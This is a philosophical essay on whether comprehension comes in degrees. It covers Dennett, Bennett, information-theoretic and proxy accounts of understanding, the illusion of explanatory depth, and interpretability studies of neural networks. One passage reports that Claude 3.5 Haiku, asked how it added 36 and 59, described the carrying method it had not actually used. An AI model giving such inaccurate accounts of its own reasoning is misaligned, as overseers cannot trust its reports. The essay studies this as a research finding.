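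The main reply to Sellars and Brandom is that a person can master some of a word's inferences and not others. Dennett gives the example of a small child who says "Daddy is a doctor." She may know that her father is therefore not a butcher, but not know that someone could be a fake doctor, or how an adoptive father differs from a biological one. Each thing she learns adds an inference, and Dennett doubted that anyone could say, except arbitrarily, how many she needs to understand the sentence.

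Real parrots can also do more than Brandom's. Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for decades, could look at two objects and say whether they had the same colour, shape or material. This falls well short of knowing everything that follows from "red", but it is more than making a sound in response to a stimulus.

A follower of Brandom can rightly insist that the imaginary parrot makes no inferences while the child makes a few, but having no coins differs from having one coin in the same way, and few people would call that a difference in kind. The child's grasp that she can be wrong is a more promising candidate. She shows it when she accepts that the "dog" in the field is a sheep, but this grasp may also develop gradually. The inferential argument describes well what the parrot lacks, but it doesn't show that a child must acquire it all at once.

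### People and chimpanzees

Clatterbuck imagines a Martian scientist to whom humans and chimpanzees look almost identical, except that humans talk, build cities and launch spacecraft. The two lineages separated only about six million years ago. Clatterbuck doubts that strengthening a few existing traits, as Darwin proposed, would produce anything like human behaviour. If it would, she asks, why hasn't evolution strengthened them in other species?

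In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the difference is one of kind. They accepted that animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another. But they thought animals cannot reason about more abstract relations, as people do when they see that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot. Gloves don't look like socks, so nobody could notice this by comparing appearances.

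If they are right, Clatterbuck's doubt about whether language could have produced comprehension becomes more pressing, because words for abstract relations are useless to a creature that can't represent those relations. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan changed his mind over the same difficulty. In 1882 he wrote that language alone had made human thought possible, but by 1894 he believed the ability to grasp relations must have come first.

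On the other side, Clatterbuck cites a review by Roger Thompson and David Oden as evidence that symbols improve animals' reasoning about relations, as Dennett would expect. In the kind of experiment they review, researchers show an ape a pair of matching objects, such as two cups, and then let it choose between another matching pair and a pair that doesn't match. To choose correctly, the ape has to notice that two pairs are alike because the objects within each pair match. Chimpanzees that had already learned symbols for "same" and "different" could do this.

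Penn and his colleagues replied that an animal could pass the test by noticing how much variety there is in each pair, without comparing any relations. Because that is possible, the test can't settle the dispute. Clatterbuck thinks animals can probably represent some relations but perhaps not others, which makes the contrast less stark.

The gap between living species is also poor evidence about how that gap arose. Every species between us and our common ancestor with chimpanzees is extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, the Martian might see a series of intermediate minds instead of a gap.

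Clatterbuck herself finds difficulties with both a sudden and a gradual origin of human comprehension. A single mutation would have had to produce an enormous change, and such mutations aren't necessarily rare enough to explain why only one species benefited. Within the last 15,000 years, blue eyes arose only once in humans, but the ability to digest milk as an adult arose many times. If human comprehension needed many separate changes, there is less reason to expect a sharp break, and six million years seems a short time for them all to evolve.

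Clatterbuck sees more promise in mergers, where two things with separate histories combine and can do far more together than apart. Dennett himself suggested that brains merged with words, which had been evolving by their own kind of natural selection. A merger could produce a real discontinuity out of existing parts. Gradualists therefore still need to answer Clatterbuck's question with a better explanation, but the question doesn't show that they can't.

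### When is it right to talk of beliefs?

Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closes its switch because it perceives that the room is below 65°F, wants the room to be at 65°F and thinks that closing the switch will warm it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) agreed with much of Dennett's philosophy but thought this claim went too far, for reasons unrelated to thermostats being machines.

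Bennett proposed that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He called this the unity condition. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One simple rule covers everything it does, so there is no need to suppose that it wants food or thinks food is near.

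A fox, by contrast, may stalk a rabbit it has seen, dig for a beetle it has heard or tip over a bin that smells of chicken. The sights, sounds and smells have no physical feature in common, and neither do the movements, but each time the fox does something likely to get it food. A physiologist might explain any one of these episodes in greater depth, but would miss what they share and would have no basis for predicting that the fox will find some way to go after the rabbit.

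Bennett also allowed for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a piece of windblown bark gets no food, but the bark looked like a fly, and snapping would have worked on a fly. So the test is whether the behaviour would be likely to bring food if things were as they appeared.

The same method can help us decide what an animal believes or wants. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it might want the others to think a leopard is nearby, or only want them to climb a tree. If it calls only when climbing is the right response, the second, simpler explanation is enough. If it also calls when the others ought to hide or keep still, we have some reason to think it wants them to know about the leopard.

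The thermostat fails the condition because it has one kind of input and one kind of output. Bennett accepted that attributing beliefs to something can be more or less justified, but he noted that some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Searle's "zero" was similar, but Bennett gave a reason for his that anyone can check by watching what the thing does.

Gradualists can reply by imagining a thermostat that is improved step by step. An engineer could let it close the blinds, shut a window or light a second boiler, and give it a weather forecast and a sensor that detects whether anyone is home. At some point it would become useful to say that it was trying to keep people warm, but no single improvement would make that description useful. That seems right, but it is compatible with Bennett's main point, because some things can clearly fall outside a scale even if its lower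 end is vague.

This is a problem for Dennett's "sorta" series, which began with a processor that "sorta" understands addition. The processor adds when it receives an instruction to add, and one rule covers all of that behavior. By Bennett's standard, it has no belief about addition, not even a tiny amount.

Of the four arguments, Bennett's comes closest to showing a difference in kind, although it is about belief rather than comprehension. A fox can believe a rabbit is in the burrow without knowing why eating keeps it alive. The unity condition specifies what a creature needs to be on the scale at all, but leaves open whether there is another difference in kind higher up.

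### How gradual causes can have abrupt effects

If you cool a glass of water from 20°C to 1°C, you get colder water, but if you keep cooling it, it will normally freeze at about 0°C. Ice keeps its shape, and a thick enough layer will carry a skater. Nothing has been added to the water, and its temperature has only fallen gradually. Searle himself used solidity and liquidity as examples of real features that come from the behaviour of molecules, none of which is solid or liquid.

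Ice differs from water in temperature, which is a difference in degree, and in keeping its shape, which is a difference in kind. It would be silly to argue about which of the two the difference really is. Some disputes about comprehension may be like this, with one side talking about the causes and the other about the results.

Water freezes abruptly without any extra ingredient, so an abrupt change doesn't prove that one is present. But freezing also weakens Dennett's argument. He inferred from a long series of intermediates that there is no principled line where comprehension begins. Water also passes through a long series of temperatures as it cools, yet its freezing point is a principled line. Dennett's inference works only if comprehension changes about as smoothly as the things that produce it. His plateaus suggest that he didn't expect it to change perfectly smoothly, and neural networks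 sometimes learn a task abruptly after long training.

Some gradual changes have large effects without any fixed threshold. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, so he says we might call only that one a mind. But he denies that anything mysterious happens at a critical speed. The machine's speed matters relative to its surroundings. A robot that takes two seconds to react might manage on a quiet lane but be hit at once on a motorway.

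Defenders of a difference in kind still have to show that comprehension is more like freezing than like the robot's reaction time. They need to name an ability that comprehending creatures have and merely competent ones lack completely, and describe it without using the word "understand". They then have to show that this ability appears abruptly even when measured on a fine scale. A pass-or-fail test can make steady improvement look like a leap, as when a student's mark rises from 49 to 51 and the pass mark is 50. Finally, they have to show that comprehension consists in this ability, rather than merely tending to occur with it.

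Learning to count is one of the more promising cases for a difference in kind. Many small children can recite the numbers up to ten but will grab a handful of toys if asked for four. Over many months they learn to hand over one toy, then two, then three. Then, fairly suddenly, they can count out any number they can recite, as though they had realised what counting is for. But many can do this before they understand why counting works. When researchers put five toys in a box, added one more and asked whether there were now six or seven, many of the children who had only recently learned to count did little better than guess.

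## What a degree of comprehension measures

A child who has learned to count out toys understands numbers better than one who just grabs a handful. It is harder to say how much better, because it isn't obvious what to measure. We could look at how well each child answers questions about numbers, how much each has to memorise to answer them, or how each pictures numbers. Computer scientists and philosophers have developed all of these ideas, and the measures can rank the same two people differently.

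### Scoring the answers

In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding purely by how well a person or thing answers questions. They begin with a scope, which is a set of questions and the probability that each one comes up. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, because we expect different things of a fifteen-year-old and a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal.

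Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". An agent understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its chance of giving a ridiculous answer is below a tiny limit, such as 1 in 1,000. It can still get some questions wrong. It can also answer "I don't know", which is ridiculous for "What is 1 + 1?" but ideal for an unsolved question.

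The limit on ridiculous answers detects failures that an average can hide. Wilsson's beavers, for example, would score well on average at repairing dams, but plastering a loudspeaker with mud would count as a ridiculous answer.

Nobody can ask every question in an interesting scope, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham sample questions at random and work out how confident the tester can be. Suppose we want to show that an agent gives ridiculous answers less than 1% of the time. Imagine an agent whose true rate is exactly 1%. It has a 0.99 chance of avoiding a ridiculous answer on any one question, and a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37%, of avoiding one on a hundred questions in a row. A clean run of a hundred therefore proves little. For 95% confidence, we need a run so long that this agent would get through it at most 5% of the time:

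0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 questions without a ridiculous answer. If the agent gives three ridiculous answers, we need nearly 1,000 questions to reach the same conclusion.

Stricter limits need much more testing. To be 95% sure that an agent will get through its next hundred questions without a ridiculous answer, its rate of ridiculous answers must be no more than about 1 in 2,000. Showing that takes nearly 6,000 answers, none of them ridiculous. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb. If a person marks each answer for $10, the test costs $100,000.

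No school could set an exam that long. Teachers instead ask pupils to explain their answers, which can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose half the questions are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent explains a correct procedure for multiplying. If it always follows that procedure, it will never give a ridiculous answer about multiplication. Its overall rate of ridiculous answers will then be below 1% as long as its rate on literature is below 2%, which we can establish with about 150 literature questions instead of 300 mixed ones. If its explanations covered nine-tenths of the scope, 29 questions from the rest would be enough.

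The saving depends on two assumptions: that the agent actually used the procedure it described, and that it would follow that procedure without fail wherever it fits. A pupil who can recite the steps of long multiplication may still forget to carry a digit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also require an explanation to be a definite procedure, such as a formula or code, because words can sound convincing but explain nothing, as they saw with ChatGPT in 2023.

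By this measure, an agent comprehends more if it has a higher average score, gives fewer ridiculous answers or can handle a wider scope. These all come in degrees, but the definition turns them into a pass or a fail. If the threshold is 0.7, for example, an agent that averages 0.69 doesn't understand and one that averages 0.70 may, although they are almost equally good. The tester is free to choose another threshold, so Dennett, who objected only to principled lines, could accept this one.

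The two scores can also conflict. Suppose one agent averages 0.95 but gives a ridiculous answer once in 50 questions, while another averages 0.75 and does so once in 10,000. With the limits above, only the second understands. The second seems the right choice for advice about medicines, but we might prefer the first for help with a crossword.

A defender of Searle will object that this measures only competence at answering questions, and that the Chinese room would answer them all correctly. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that kind of result. They follow the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is nothing more than our idea of its practical effects. In their view, if no answer would ever reveal that the room lacked understanding, then it understands. The position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how comprehension differs from competence, because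 it treats comprehension as competence that is broad and dependable enough.

### Saying more with less

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld 2019) starts from the observation that logic students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts about logic than Wilkenfeld can. A student may have memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps that Wilkenfeld never learned by heart but can reconstruct from a few rules and some general know-how. He also remembers a fellow graduate student who memorised a whole proof to write it out quickly, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten one step.

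Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding something means having a small store of information and being able to generate a lot more from it. Under his definition, which sets no threshold, one person understands a thing more than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. Whether we simply say that someone "understands" depends on the context. Wilkenfeld understands logic by the standards of his classroom, but perhaps not if he is competing for a job with the great twentieth-century logician Alfred Tarski.

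This allows for very small amounts of understanding. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she has some understanding of why. His spouse, who has also been stuck in meetings, understands better because she can work out what probably held him up and how he felt about it.

Information theory measures the length of a representation in bits. Suppose someone has to remember a string of 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1. Storing the digits one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the digits alternate (010101...) except in three places, someone who notices this can store the rule and a list of the exceptions. Identifying one position among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the list takes about 30. If the rule takes 50, the total is about 80 bits instead of 1,000.

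To measure how well a model M compresses data D, we add the length of the model, L(M), to the length of whatever we still have to store once we have the model, L(D|M). A lower total means better compression. Wilkenfeld thinks we could in principle use a measure like this to compare how well people understand something.

We have to count both lengths because we can nearly always make a model fit old data more closely by making it more complicated. Wilkenfeld considers 22 points scattered around a simple curve. A far wigglier curve passes closer to the points, but partly by following random errors, so it will predict the next point less accurately. His view implies, awkwardly, that the wiggly curve would give more understanding to someone who cared only about those 22 points, and he accepts this.

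*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates why shortening a description is not enough for comprehension. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler reduced these records to three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. A stenographer could also have made Brahe's records much shorter by rewriting them in shorthand.

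Kepler could use his laws to predict where Venus would be on a later night, but the stenographer could not do this with the shorthand. The laws save space because planets move in regular ways, while the shorthand saves space because the same words recur in Brahe's catalogue, so the stenographer has learned something about his notation but nothing about the sky.

Wilkenfeld can reply that his definition requires useful information, and the shorthand provides none about where the planets will go. He also doubts that people would often find it helpful to compress things as a stenographer or a computer does. But this reply depends heavily on what counts as useful. To a historian who wants to know exactly what Brahe wrote down one night, the shorthand is more useful than Kepler's laws, but the stenographer still doesn't understand the planets better than Kepler.

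Making one part of a system shorter can also make another part longer. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single connective that means "not both". They then need only one connective, but "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". Hardly anyone can reason in that language. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, though they add that the discovery advanced the understanding of logic. So whether the smaller vocabulary shows more understanding depends on what one is trying to understand.

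### Why not just measure competence?

Queloz and Beckmann think compression comes from understanding but is not the same thing. In their view, someone understands a subject if they have a mental model of it, an internal representation that preserves how the parts of the subject depend on one another. They don't need to store separately what the model lets them predict. Their understanding is deeper if the model is shorter, is more accurate or applies to more cases. On this account, Newton understood planetary motion more deeply than Kepler because his laws explained why the planets obeyed Kepler's and also covered moons, comets and falling objects.

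Queloz and Beckmann care about mental models because we rely on pilots, doctors and mechanics whom we have never seen at work, and we need to know who will cope when something unusual happens. They call that ability robust competence. It is hard to observe because most days are routine, and a person who has only learned the routine will look just as good. A quicker test is to ask a mechanic why the engine overheats and what would happen if the thermostat got stuck. A mechanic who can answer probably has a model that will also work for faults nobody has mentioned.

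Queloz and Beckmann suggest that we have the concept of understanding because it is a convenient proxy for robust competence, and that we use it to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. They call this the Proxy Hypothesis.

If competence is what matters to us, we might define understanding as competence. Brandom comes close to doing so when he treats understanding as practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus says that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann disagree, partly because competence has many possible sources. Achilles owed most of his success in battle to strength, speed and reflexes, whereas Kepler owed his success in astronomy almost entirely to his grasp of how planets move. Describing both only as competent would leave out what each relied on.

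Queloz and Beckmann also point out that two people with the same record can still differ. One pupil gets full marks by memorising the answers and another by working them out. We should trust only the second with a new kind of problem, but we can't tell this from their marks. The pupils differ in how their minds are organised, which is what Queloz and Beckmann want the word "understanding" to describe.

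Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, defends the opposite view. He thinks that understanding is an ability, and that a mental model may be a cause of this ability but is not the ability itself. We find out whether someone's model is correct by seeing what they can do. He could say that the two pupils also differ in ability, and that a harder exam would show this.

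This disagreement hardly matters in a classroom, because both sides would set the harder exam. It matters more if we can examine how an agent reaches its answers before it meets an unfamiliar problem. For Queloz and Beckmann, examining this could show directly whether the agent understands, but for Ylikoski it could only help us predict how the agent will perform. Ylikoski's view is easier to test, but Queloz and Beckmann's has an advantage for assessing Dennett's claim, because it keeps competence and comprehension apart and so lets us ask how one produces the other.

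Queloz and Beckmann also explain why human understanding so often consists of a few simple principles. People have limited memories, they have to show others that they know what they are doing, and they have to teach. A model that nobody can put into words serves all of those purposes poorly. But if a system has plenty of memory and we reward it only for accurate predictions, it doesn't need to keep its model simple.

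They expect such a system to end up with "opaque understanding", a model that predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to state, check in conversation or pass on. Their examples are large climate models and today's neural networks. A historian's understanding of why wars break out, by contrast, is fairly easy to explain but not much use for predicting the next war.

Good predictions don't prove that a system has even opaque understanding. It may have picked up accidental patterns in its data, as the stenographer did with the catalogue, instead of learning how the subject works. Being unable to explain something doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. A chess grandmaster may sense that a position is strong and be unable to say why, and Queloz and Beckmann are willing to count this sense as a mental model.

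### The zipper problem

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people are bad at judging how well they understand things, so we can't simply rely on asking them. Their participants first learned to rate understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the instructions illustrated low, middling and high levels with explanations of a crossbow.

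Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the rest of the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they rated their initial knowledge again after each stage. The ratings kept falling, and many people were shocked at how little they had known.

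Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers used two of the original studies to calculate its size as 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average later rating is lower than about two-thirds of the earlier ones.

The participants' overconfidence depended on what they were asked about. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, note that the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories. People who think they can cook pasta are usually right, but they often believe they know how a zipper works when they can't explain how the slider joins the teeth.

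Wilson discusses a more mundane explanation, regression to the mean. If someone gives an unusually high rating partly by chance, their next rating will probably be lower. But by the same reasoning unusually low ratings should rise, so it isn't clear why the average should fall. When Wilson tested people again a week later, they still overrated their understanding to some extent, even of devices they had already tried to explain.

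*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that after people tried to explain one phenomenon, they also rated their understanding of unrelated ones lower. Failing to explain one subject can't reduce a person's understanding of another, so this makes self-ratings look even less like measurements.

The illusion has several plausible causes. Keil suggested that people mistake what they can see in an object for knowledge in their heads, and that they rarely find out they can't explain things because they rarely have to. They may also assume that they know how a part works because they know what it does. Someone can say that the brakes stop the car without knowing what happens between the pedal and the wheel.

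Ordinary language encourages this last mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A person can understand the speaker very well in one sense and hardly at all in the other.

Education doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that graduates overrate their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not their ability to explain everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and mentions recent views that scientists' explanations may not be so different. Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the illusion too, partly because they depend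 on colleagues in other specialities whose work they are not competent to judge.

These results should affect what we compare animals and machines with. Most people comprehend a few things well and many things just well enough to use them, and they can't reliably tell which are which. So we shouldn't treat human comprehension as the top of the scale and look for gaps only in everything else. An animal or a machine that can do something without being able to explain it may be in the same position as a person who can do up a zipper but can't explain how it works.

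### More than one scale

Ylikoski suggests three rough measures of how well someone understands a thing: how much of it they can control or repair, how widely and precisely they can predict what it will do, and how many different questions about it they can answer. He says each is a guide only when other things are equal, and often they aren't. One person may know a computer's software and another its hardware. We can say exactly what each understands about the computer, but it may be pointless to ask which of them understands it more.

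Similarly, suppose an engineer has run the fans at the Eastgate Centre for twenty years. She can hear which fan is about to fail and knows which offices will be too warm tomorrow, but she can't say why the concrete teeth in the floor cool the air better than a flat slab would. Mick Pearce can explain that and could adapt the design to a different climate, but he might not be able to repair a fan. The engineer's comprehension is broader in some ways because it covers more of the day-to-day faults. Pearce's goes deeper into the reasons, transfers better to new buildings and is easier to put into words.

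Some comparisons are still easy. A termite knows less about every aspect of the building than either of them, so both comprehend it more than the termite does. One agent comprehends more than another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If each is better in some respect, there may be no overall answer to which comprehends more.

We can always produce an overall ranking by giving each ability a weight and adding up the scores, as schools do with exam marks. But the result may depend on the weights. Queloz and Beckmann's own formula shows how. They add the length of what a model fails to predict to the length of the model itself, multiplied by a number, λ, that says how much simplicity matters. Here are two imaginary models of the same subject, with lengths in bits:

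| | Length of the model | Length of what it fails to predict | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short model | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Long model | 600 | 200 | 800 | 1,400 |

A lower total is better, so the long model is preferable when λ is 1 and the short one when λ is 2. They tie when λ is 1.4. Queloz and Beckmann say that different settings may call for different values. A physicist looking for a general law has reason to set λ high, while an ethnographer recording the details of one culture has reason to set it lower, and neither is mistaken about the models.

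In people, the different abilities usually go together closely enough that a single word for them is useful. Someone who can explain why an engine overheats can probably also predict what will make it overheat and deal with a fault they haven't seen before. This makes the Proxy Hypothesis plausible. But the abilities need not go together. A system with opaque understanding might predict better than any human expert while explaining less than a first-year student.

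Comprehension can be a matter of degree in each of several respects without there being a single scale that ranks every creature and machine. Dennett's slope with plateaus and his tower with four floors both suggest a single scale, but his gradualism doesn't need one. Both sides of the dispute may then be partly right, because some abilities could develop smoothly while others appear suddenly. For example, a lineage of animals might get steadily better at coping with new situations over millions of years, but be unable to explain anything until it had language.

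It also means that nobody can sensibly require "enough comprehension" without saying enough of what. The engineer is the better choice to run Eastgate during a heatwave, but people investigating why its cooling failed would want to hear from Pearce as well.

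## What tests of AI models show about degrees of comprehension

Researchers can examine an AI model in ways that they can't examine an architect or a termite. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the outputs. Researchers can save a copy of the network at every stage of training, read all its weights, and alter some of them to see how its outputs change. They can therefore check whether an ability that seems to appear suddenly really does, and whether a right answer came from a grasp of the subject or from a shortcut.

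### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. The count returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. They trained the network repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

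An AI model trained on addition sums soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Its answers barely changed for thousands of passes through the data. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

The finished network was not looking up answers in a table. It turned each number into an angle, so that the number *a* became *a*/113 of a full circle. Turning by *a* and then by *b* ends in the same place as turning by the answer, and going past a full circle subtracts 113 automatically. The network then scored every possible answer *c* with a formula that reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct:

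cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *k* is a whole number that sets how fast the circle turns. One slow circle isn't precise enough, because with *k* = 1 an answer that is wrong by 1 still scores 0.998. The network used five faster circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and combined their scores. For example, 21 is 8 too high as an answer to 55 + 71. It scores 0.998 on the circle with *k* = 14, but −0.99 on the one with *k* = 35. If all five circles count equally, 21 gets a total of about 1.4 and the correct answer, 13, gets 5.

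Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished network's method, they measured how much of that method was already present in earlier copies. They tested how well each copy did using only the five circles, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it gradually built the circles, while its results on new sums stayed poor. Those results jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers because the training procedure penalised large weights and the circles needed less weight than the memorised sums.

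So the general method was already in place when the test score jumped. This supports Dennett, because the ability grew steadily when measured on a finer scale. An observer who saw only the answers would have thought that the network went suddenly from rote learning to real addition.

The experiment still gives some support to the view that competence and comprehension differ in kind. The memorised table and the circles are different ways of adding, and no number of extra entries would have turned the table into circles. The network's reliance on each changed gradually, but that doesn't make the difference between them a matter of degree.

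The smooth curve is also visible only in hindsight. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually work out such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards, but they had no general way to predict when one would happen. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) is an attempt to provide one by fitting a formula for the timing to 384 training set-ups.

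### Gradual learning with a sharp threshold

Later experiments complicate this account. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both the share of the sums that a network saw in training and the size of the clock, using many sizes up to 397 hours. They trained 50 networks for each combination. At the end of training, they measured how concentrated each network's internal activity was in a few patterns. High concentration is a sign that the network has organised the numbers instead of storing them separately.

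On small clocks, this changed gradually as the share of sums increased. On larger clocks, the change became increasingly abrupt and happened at a share of roughly 40%. Bi and colleagues tested whether this was a true threshold or only a steep slope by measuring how much the 50 networks differed from one another. Those differences kept growing as the clocks got larger, as they should near a true threshold, whereas on a steep slope they should level off. On a standard score for comparing such explanations, the threshold scored 16.8 points better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence.

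This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which followed a network as it trained, whereas Bi and colleagues compared networks that had finished training. A network may build its method gradually even if a small difference in the number of examples determines whether it ends up with one. The 40% figure also doesn't apply to every network that learns addition, since the 2023 network succeeded with 30%.

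Bi and colleagues ruled out only one simple kind of smooth change, and they could not tell whether anything jumps at the threshold. A threshold doesn't have to involve an abrupt change like the freezing of water. Iron gradually loses its magnetism as it is heated, but the last of it disappears at an exact temperature, about 770°C. If learning can be like that, there could be a principled line even without a jump.

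Other networks may not learn the way the 2023 network did. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that improved abruptly without ever memorising its data, and suggests that "grokking" may refer to several different things.

Something similar seems to happen in language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved copies of a model with seven billion weights in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. The model often got better at test questions well after it had stopped improving on the related training text. This happened at different times for different material, and the delay was longer for harder mathematics. A large model may therefore have no single moment when it starts to understand. But ten copies are too few to show whether each improvement was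 sudden or just fast.

### The right sum and the wrong explanation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), several processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and a third determined that it ended in 95. Together they produced the right answer. The first two would nearly have been enough, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

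When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The model had actually used a different method. This is probably because it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them by being corrected whenever it predicted the wrong number.

The model could explain why a method of addition works but not how it was adding, and comprehension requires both. This also undermines Leyton-Brown and Shoham's shortcut of asking an agent fewer test questions if it explains its procedure, because the model didn't use the procedure it described.

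People make the same mistake. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 and subtracting 1 might well describe carrying if a teacher asked how they did it. The small model in the experiment did the sum without writing out any steps. A model that writes out its steps and then relies on them may describe its method more accurately. One example also can't show how often models misdescribe their methods.

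### Defining a rhyme scheme without being able to use it

A teacher can check whether a pupil understands haiku with a few questions, because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give that definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this holds for language models.

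"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a person's interpretation of a concept as a function, *f*, that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and calls the correct interpretation *f*\*. A "keystone" is a small set of questions chosen so that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on them agrees with it on all the others. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers every keystone question correctly but still misinterprets the concept. If models can do that, an exam designed for people doesn't show whether a model understands the subject.

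The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Say whether an example fits the concept | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
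| Change an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 40% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the figure in that row and report it as 0.55. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

The researchers also asked each model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. In another test, each model made up questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and marked its answers. Here o3-mini did worse. About 33% of its marks were wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. So even two measures of self-consistency can rank the same models in opposite orders.

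These results are hard to place on a single scale. A child can usually pick out dogs long before she can define "dog", so in people a good definition is a sign that they already have the simpler abilities. The models learned from a huge amount of text full of definitions, and could recite one without having those abilities.

The study didn't give people the same tests, so some readers will suspect that people would fail them too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but testing people would be more convincing. Some of the answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't show how often models from late 2026 would fail.

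Failing a task doesn't always mean lacking the concept, either. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model may pass a test because its training data contained the questions, or fail because of some difficulty unrelated to what the test measures. For example, a model trained only on written words may be bad at rhyming even if it knows what a rhyme scheme is.

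### Three tiers of mechanism

Millière and Buckner also recommend looking inside the model and changing something there to see whether its answers change. In one such experiment, researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model then became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". This shows that the model was using the information, not just storing it.

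Beckmann and Queloz gather evidence of this kind and sort it into three tiers, each of which involves seeing a different sort of connection.

The lowest level is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and the model was asked what its physical form was, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

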